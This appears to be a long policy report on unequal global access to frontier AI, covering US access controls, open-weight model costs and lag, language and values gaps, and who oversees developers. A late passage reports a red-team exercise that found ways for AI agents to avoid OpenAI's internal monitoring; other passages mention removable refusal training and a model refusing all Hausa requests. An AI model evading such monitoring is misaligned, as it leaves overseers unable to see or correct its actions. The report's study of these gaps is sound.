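Training a powerful model takes a lot of advanced chips, and BIS considers controls on them necessary for American national security. A government can count chips and block their export, though smugglers get some through. Without controls outside China, a Chinese company could set up or rent a data centre in a country that did little to check who was using the chips. Caps on countries like Kenya would have limited that risk even if Kenya's own plans were harmless.

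The case for controlling models rests on what they can help people do. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker could use it against a hospital in any country, so Kenyans also benefit if the American government keeps it away from criminals. An official who has just learned that Fable's safeguards can fail might reasonably suspend access before investigating. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually get around all the safeguards of a model like this.

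The order probably did little to stop attackers in this case. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. The order barred a nurse in France from using Fable but left a criminal in Ohio legally free to use it. Controls based on what a user asks for, such as Anthropic's filters, target the danger more directly.

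Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticised the lack of formal tests or agreed thresholds. Much of the security case is unaffected by these criticisms. A government could follow such a process and still act quickly in an emergency, if it had to publish its reasons soon afterwards.

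### What dependent countries can do

Even a fair American process would not by itself give people in other countries a vote. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. Americans who dislike the framework can ask Congress to hold hearings or change the law, but Kenyans, for example, have no representatives there.

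The June order gave new support to people who want their countries to build their own AI. In India, some proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, and others called for more use of models that anyone can download (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). India could afford such a fund, but $5 billion is about a third of Rwanda's annual national income.

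According to a University of Surrey white paper, it is all but impossible for Britain to compete with the United States and China. The paper recommends running frontier models on British soil to protect against a "foreign kill switch". Local hosting would help if a cable broke, but much less against an order like the one in June, which applied to foreigners wherever the model ran.

Foreign customers may become easier to cut off. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do so in June, American customers could have kept using Fable, and the government would probably have felt less pressure to restore access for everyone else.

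Commercial competition may be the main restraint on US controls. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad. A country that can switch suppliers has some bargaining power even if it has no AI developers of its own, but it then depends partly on China.

### Carnegie's compute coalition

Four days before the order against Anthropic, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy proposed a more cooperative arrangement in their Carnegie paper. They want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that build data centres, secure supplies of chips and minerals, and work together on safety research. Their proposed partners include Australia, Canada, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Members would get better access to chips under a system modelled on the Diffusion Rule, perhaps negotiated with allies rather than imposed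 on them.

They argue that the United States needs partners because its own electricity supply and public tolerance for data centres are limited. Its partners would earn money from hosting and get a seat at the table when governments set rules for AI. They also make a safety argument. Authoritarian governments tend to hide failures, and a close race tempts everyone to cut corners, so a clear democratic lead would leave more time for caution. (Whether concentrating computing power in this way really makes AI safer is a separate question.)

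The June order exposed a weakness in this plan. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan are the kind of partners the coalition would include, but they lost access on the same terms as everyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that allies have reason to worry about American reliability. To reassure them, the coalition would need binding limits on such orders, or at least a requirement that the United States consult members first, and an American president might not accept either.

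The plan also gives almost no role to low-income countries. The financial model behind it compares ten countries, none of them in Africa. Africa appears mainly as a market that data centres in the Gulf could serve, and Kenya as an example of a country where a data centre might be foreign-run. A country's influence in the coalition would depend on what it can offer, such as fast permits, land, clean power, capital or technical skill. Countries that don't take part "will have little say in the matter".

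Kenya could offer geothermal power but would struggle to provide the capital. Malawi, a low-income democracy, is short of both electricity and money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to keep working with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy but can build data centres quickly. Their plan could give a rich autocracy more influence over AI than a poor democracy.

Guaranteeing poorer countries access to chips would take up little of the coalition's supply. If each of the 25 or so low-income countries received 1,700 H100s, the number that the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year, the total would be about 42,500. By December 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100. The countries would still need money and electricity to use their share, and having the chips would not give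 them a vote on the coalition's rules.

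## Open-weight models and falling prices as a route to access

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its users can keep a copy in case the developer withdraws it. Users of Fable 5 had no such copy when Anthropic switched the model off in June 2026. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of the current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026.

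### What a download includes

A downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the main advantages of open-weight models. Users can run the model without sending any data back to the developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and count on it to stay the same. This stability matters in medicine, where a health ministry that has tested a model on local cases can keep using exactly that version.

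People who download an open-weight model still need chips, electricity and engineers to run it. Developers usually don't release the training data or much of the method, so users can't find out exactly what the model learned from or repeat the training. A university in Nairobi could fine-tune K3.1 Pro to write better Swahili, but it would depend on Moonshot for a successor, and Moonshot might decide not to release one.

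Licences also vary. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the company's own licence, so a business that wants to sell access to the model would need to check the terms.

### What it would cost a ministry or a university

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a further-trained version of the company's earlier model K3, so it should need about the same hardware. Most of K3's weights take up 4 bits each, or half a byte:

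$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{byte} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}$$

The actual files come to 1.56 terabytes, because some of the weights take up more space. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could hold the model, with almost no room left for users' conversations. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, runs K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $561,000 for a full year. At the average African rental price in May 2026, $13.55 per chip per hour, the same 32 chips would cost $3.8 million a year.

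Buying the chips might be slightly cheaper than renting them from Hyperstack. *System requirements?*, a user's post on the download site Hugging Face, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, or roughly $1 million for 32. Spread over four years, that is $250,000 a year. Interest at 18 percent would add $180,000, and electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour about $67,000. The total is close to $500,000 a year, not counting a building or engineers. Engineers are essential because the model is split across all the chips, so a fault in one machine can stop the whole service.

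The alternative is to pay Moonshot for each request. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If a health worker sends 2,000 tokens of notes and the model produces 1,600, including the reasoning it writes before its answer, the request costs 2 cents.

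| Requests per day | Moonshot's service, per year | 32 H100s rented from Hyperstack, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7,300 | $561,000 |
| 10,000 | $73,000 | $561,000 |
| 100,000 | $730,000 | $561,000, if they could handle the load |

The two options cost the same at about 77,000 requests a day. A university with 20,000 students would reach that level only if its students averaged nearly four questions each per day, all year. The machines would also have to produce an average of 1,400 tokens a second, and far more at busy times. GMI Cloud, another company that rents out chips, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a full-scale service, which would double the cost.

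Long tasks use up the budget faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent an average of $2.11 per task when it evaluated the model (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, a ministry would break even at around 730 tasks a day.

Moonshot can charge so little per request because customers around the world keep its machines busy. For most ministries and universities, the hosted service is much cheaper than buying their own machines. A ministry that can't legally send patient records abroad may still have a good reason to buy them.

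There are cheaper ways to benefit from open weights. Other companies can host the same model, so a customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another without changing models. An African operator such as Cassava could host the model in a South African data centre. A ministry could also choose a smaller model. Thunder Compute, which also rents out chips, recommends Moonshot's older K2.6 and K2.7, which fit on a single server. Renting a server with eight H100s would cost about $140,000 a year at Hyperstack's rate.

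Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A rural clinic with a solar panel and one good computer could therefore run a model close to last year's best, at least on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

### How far open-weight models trail

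Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. In symbols, the lag on day $t$ is

$$L(t) = t - \min\{\,s : C(s) \ge O(t)\,\}$$

where $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score on day $t$ and $C(s)$ the best closed score by day $s$. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, or about three months.

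The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo matched the score of Claude Fable 5, which US officials withheld from foreigners in June, so anyone can now download a model that does as well on this general index.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own general index averaged four months between January and May 2026. For cyber abilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models in October with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had measured a cyber lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

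Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If open-weight developers do this more than other developers, public test scores will overstate how well their models work in a clinic.

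All these estimates compare models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind what the leading companies can do.

### Falling prices and a lasting gap

Hosted AI is also becoming cheaper, whether the model is open or closed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, so after $t$ years a task that first cost $P_0$ costs roughly

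$$P(t) = P_0 \times 0.53^{4t} \approx \frac{P_0}{13^{\,t}}$$

A task that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973.

The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, starting at a rate of 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Open-weight models are probably part of that competition, since any company with enough chips can sell access to them.

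The price in their most striking example fell much faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, or 47 percent a quarter, the price would have fallen about 45-fold. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the cost of real work. A clinic, for example, has to pay someone to check the answers, and that person's salary doesn't fall with the price of the model.

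A poor country can gain a great deal from open-weight models and falling prices but still not catch up. If open-weight models always trail closed ones by four months, they improve just as fast but the gap never closes. In early 2026, that gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The price of any given level of ability falls quickly, but the newest abilities are still expensive when they first appear. When K3.1 Pro came out, Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index and cost twice as much.

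Companies with the best closed models can use the income from them to train the next ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. It expects open models to do well in repetitive, automated work. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term gap as a question of economics more than of ability.

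Closed developers can also compete on price. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten closed developers less than people think, because closed models are getting cheaper at any given level of ability. K3.1 Pro, for example, costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

How much the gap matters depends on the task. A clinical officer who wants a second opinion on a child's symptoms needs a model that is good enough, and a newer model elsewhere doesn't make hers worse. But a bank defending its network does worse if attackers have a better model than its security staff, and a software company in Lagos does worse if the London company it competes with for contracts has a better one.

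Falling prices also make it riskier for a ministry to buy hardware. If the price of a hosted model as capable as K3.1 Pro fell to a thirteenth in a year, the break-even point would rise from 77,000 requests a day to about a million. The ministry could recover some of the difference by running a newer, smaller model on the same chips and serving more people. But it would still be repaying the loan on hardware it bought when hosted service cost much more.

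### Where Chinese models have spread

DeepSeek became popular in Africa in 2025, but Microsoft estimates that its market share was largest in China (89 percent), Belarus (56 percent), Cuba (49 percent) and Russia (43 percent). American AI services are restricted or unavailable in several of these countries. DeepSeek made little progress in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives that suited them.

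Microsoft gives two main reasons for DeepSeek's popularity in Africa. The first is that the chatbot is completely free, so users don't need a subscription or a credit card. Prepaid airtime helped mobile phones spread in Africa for a similar reason. The second is that Chinese companies, including Huawei, have promoted DeepSeek through partnerships and built it into phone companies' services.

Businesses and software developers, who pay by the token, can save a lot with some Chinese models. On security tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

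Microsoft's method counts visits to DeepSeek's own service, so its figures are little help in estimating how many Africans run downloaded copies. Someone in Nairobi who uses the free chatbot depends on a Chinese company much as a ChatGPT user depends on an American one. Open weights make this dependence easier to escape because a Kenyan phone company could host its own copy, though it would need the chips.

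### Inspecting and controlling a released model

Open release makes it easier for outsiders to inspect a model. Researchers in Nairobi need no agreement with Moonshot to test K3.1 Pro. They could rent Hyperstack's 32 chips for a week for about $10,800, see how the model handles Kenyan treatment guidelines and publish what they find. They could also study its internal calculations, which users of a hosted chatbot can't see. If they found a fault, they might be able to correct it in their own copy by fine-tuning, though they couldn't make Moonshot correct it.

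Governments use this access too. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It found the Chinese model about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, with mixed performance on safeguards and security.

But nobody, including the developer, can recall a model once its weights are released. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, added a new filter to Fable in June. If Moonshot found a serious danger in K3.1 Pro, it could take down the download page but couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

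People who download a model's weights can also often easily reverse the training that makes it decline harmful requests, according to AISI. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially dangerous cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

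People in poorer countries bear some of this risk whether or not they use the models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. A hospital with no security staff is likely to install updates late, which gives attackers more time. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but defenders need access to the best closed models to make full use of it.

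Developers can reduce the danger before they release a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Leaving material out is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing ability has to supply the knowledge themselves, though they can still try if they have the weights and enough computing power.

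## Whose languages and values AI models are trained and tested on

When Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, it made a decision for everyone who downloads the model. Developers make similar decisions about languages and values. If a clinical officer in rural Kenya types a question in Swahili, those decisions affect how good an answer she gets and how much the answer costs.

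### How developers set a model's behaviour

A developer first trains a model to predict the text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. The model can then continue a sentence but isn't yet a useful assistant. Next, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and on feedback from people or other AI models about which of several answers is best. Some developers also guide this training with a specification, a document describing how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

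People in poor countries supply little of the text used to train AI models. Nearly half of the web is in English, the first language of about 5 percent of people. In FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text in languages other than English, Russian made up 13.3 percent of the documents and all African languages together made up less than 0.5 percent, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) partly blame infrastructure, because poor connections and scarce computing power make it harder for local researchers to collect and process data.

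Kenyans have also been paid to label data. In 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their labels helped OpenAI build a filter that detects such text, but OpenAI decided what its safeguards should prevent.

Developers also decide what goes into the specifications. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed parts of the Model Spec in response, but the company chose which changes to make.

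### What the same text costs in Amharic

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units AI companies charge for. Developers build the tokenizer from sample text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a less common language may break into several. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares the number of tokens a text needs in each language with the number it needs in English.

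| Tokens needed, relative to English | OpenAI (o200k) | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Meta, Llama 4 | Google, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Yoruba | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Zulu | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Amharic | 7.4 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

With OpenAI's tokenizer, a request that costs 2 cents in English would cost about 3 cents in Swahili and 15 cents in Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia and has its own script. The difference would be smaller if the model did its reasoning in English. Meta cut its own figure for Amharic by two-thirds between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, so developers can fix much of this problem.

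### Exam scores and written answers

AI models used to perform far worse in some African languages than in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card (2024) reported that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 percent on a set of school science questions in English and 62.1 percent in Swahili. In Yoruba it scored 27.3 percent, barely better than guessing. On a different set of seven tasks, including mathematics and translation, the 2025 model GPT-4.1 averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages.

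The best current models have nearly closed the gap between languages on exams. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares its models' scores in different languages on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2 percent of its English result in Swahili and 98.5 percent in Yoruba. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures are 94 and 87 percent. Users who can only afford a cheaper model therefore face a bigger language gap.

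However, a model can choose the right option without writing in Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested writing and safety together in ten African languages. The team created about 2,000 prompts per language based on local situations, with both harmful and harmless requests for each situation. Three native speakers per language checked the labels. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored a sample of the answers out of 100.

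| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap was about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna but 36 for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model that a clinic might run offline. GPT-5.6 Sol could have favoured Luna, a model from its own family, but Gemini's safety gap was also fairly small.

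A model can look safe in a language because it can barely write in it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major West African language. The model refused all of them, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated it perfectly safe. But 96.2 percent of the refusals were of low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. It was helpful on only about a quarter of harmless requests.

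### The safety institutes' joint test

Governments have begun to run tests of this kind. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from eight countries, including Kenya, and from the European Union. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

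Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. English wasn't always the safest language, and both models did better on privacy in some other languages.

In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. At least one gave acceptable answers to only about half of the attempts to bypass its safeguards. Kenya's reviewers found answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question or responded to a different one. Some answers gave part of the harmful information before refusing.

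These results are only a rough guide. The institutes mostly ran each test once, few people reviewed each language, and both models are now old. Many prompts were translations that kept foreign names and references, which can make a test less realistic.

Kenya's team assessed the Swahili answers, while Singapore's institute ran the models. The participants didn't publish which model produced which results, so a Kenyan ministry couldn't use them to choose the safer model. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that Kenya needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models itself.

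### What values surveys of models can show

A model could write perfect Swahili and still give advice that reflects the values of another country. Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told later versions to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers became more like those of people there for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

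*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models, including some from China. Two refused too many questions to be placed on a map of countries' values. The other ten all landed in the half associated with self-expression, where rich Western countries tend to be.

The exact positions were much less reliable. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

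$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much a model's answer varies when researchers repeat the same question, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much it varies when they reword the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

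A high ratio makes it hard to say whether one model is more Western than another, but it doesn't refute the finding that they lean the same way. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be small and the ratio would be high.

### Whether models can adapt to a user

A model whose answers lean towards those of rich countries on average may respond differently once it knows where a user comes from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country, including English in Kenya. It measured the distance between a model's answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any change to the prompt, the models were between 0.31 and 0.37 away. The table shows how much closer each change brought them, with negative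 numbers meaning further away.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Say the user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Tell the model to answer as someone from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Ask it to predict such a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

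The improvements look small partly because no single answer can match a divided population. If Kenyans split evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from them. The results still suggest that most of these models can predict a country's views better than they reflect those views when a user mentions living there. Asking in the local language barely helped, although *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that language could have a significant effect.

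Matching a model's answers more closely to a country's average views doesn't always serve its users better. A Kenyan asking for advice may not want the average Kenyan's opinion. Models asked to answer as people from a particular country also give less varied answers than real people do, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). Adapting a model too strongly to a country could replace a Western default with a national stereotype.

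Surveys may also be a poor guide to the advice people get. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1, for putting family and community first, to 5, for putting the individual first. The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and the largest gap was 1.85 points, for Nigeria.

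This is weaker evidence of a Western bias than it appears. The gap was 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany, so the models gave more individualist advice than expected from surveys even for a rich Western country. The comparison with surveys is also loose. For example, Jeripity Venkata compared advice about arranged marriage with people's views on divorce. The models also adapted to some extent, giving more family- and community-oriented advice when a user named a country.

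### Infrastructure or developers' priorities

Language seems to explain only a small part of the gap in AI use between countries. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared countries whose main language has little online text with all others. In the first group, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3 percent in the second. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points (plausible range 0.4 to 3.8), about a fifth of the original difference.

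Even this estimate is uncertain. Two of the four methods gave ranges that just included zero. The study also classified each country by a single main language, which puts the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the high-resource group, although many Congolese speak little French. This could hide some of the effect of language.

People also work around the problem by switching languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found that users of a free chatbot wrote in English disproportionately often where models worked badly in local languages. These people count as AI users, but their neighbours who can't write English may be unable to use the chatbot.

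Better language ability can quickly raise AI use where people are already online. Microsoft estimates that use in Japan rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 worldwide. OpenAI's models had improved on one knowledge test in Japanese, from 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80 percent with GPT-4o. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Microsoft also attributes some of the rise to government policy. A similar improvement in Hausa would probably add fewer users in Niger, where far fewer people have internet access.

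Infrastructure is a less convincing explanation for the remaining gaps in quality. Developers can all collect text from the same web, yet Amharic needs three times as many tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer as with Google's. Fairly small projects can also improve quality. Azime and colleagues used their data and an automatically expanded version of it to train a filter for harmful requests that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. Further training on such examples raised a small open-weight model's score at telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 percent.

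Google's charitable arm and the Lacuna Fund, which supports datasets for poorer countries, paid for AfriGuard. A leading AI developer could easily pay for similar work in dozens of languages. I think the remaining gaps for languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Swahili, Amharic and Hausa, mostly reflect developers' priorities.

Researchers can do some of this work without the developers by adapting open-weight models. One adapted model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained further on African languages, was the best open model in the AfriGuard tests at recognising harmful requests. But its answers scored only 55.1 for safety in African languages, well below the larger Gemma 4 31B. For languages with almost no digital text, somebody first has to write or record the material, which is hardest where few people are online.

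## Which countries take part in overseeing advanced AI

Few countries take part in the forms of oversight that can make an AI developer change anything. Researchers can adapt an open-weight model, but that doesn't give them this power over its developer.

| Form of oversight | What a developer has to do | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Obey it or risk a penalty | The US government and some American states, the European Union, China |
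| Inspection inside a company | Whatever it has agreed to | American and British organisations |
| Government testing | Usually nothing, though some developers share unreleased models by agreement | Mostly rich countries, plus Kenya |
| Scientific advice | Nothing | 40 experts from all regions |
| Diplomatic talks | Nothing | Almost every country |

### Laws that bind developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is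 less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws matter far beyond the three states because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California. The three states have about 72 million people, less than 1 percent of the world's population. People elsewhere benefit somewhat, because anyone can read a published framework and a developer that fixes a fault after an audit will probably fix it for everyone. But the incident reports go to state officials, and a Kenyan ministry whose clinics use the developer's model has no right to see them.

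A government can also set rules for foreign developers that want to sell in its market. The European Union does this through its AI Act, although in 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Okolo and Raji describe bills in Chile and Mexico that would cover AI systems run from abroad. Kenya and Nigeria have also had AI bills before their parliaments, but critics say the Kenyan bill lacks effective enforcement. A small country has little leverage because a developer that leaves its market loses few customers.

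The first binding international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, had 16 signatories by July 2025. None were from the Global Majority, Okolo and Raji's term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had not signed, though they helped draft the treaty.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

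OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some redactions are clearly necessary, for example to avoid helping attackers, but readers outside the company can't easily tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company's reputation.

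METR has less authority than a bank examiner. It is at Anthropic because the company invited it, while an examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank.

Inspectors without legal powers can still change what a company does. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

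All four of OpenAI's assessors are based in the United States or Britain. They may find faults that would harm Kenyans, but they are not obliged to look for such faults, and no Kenyan institution helps decide what they examine.

### Government testing and Kenya's place in it

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that wasn't a high-income country. The network can't compel developers to do anything, and its members mostly pay for their own work.

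Members of the network don't all get to test the same models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release. In the network's multilingual exercise, Kenya's team assessed only models that anyone could download.

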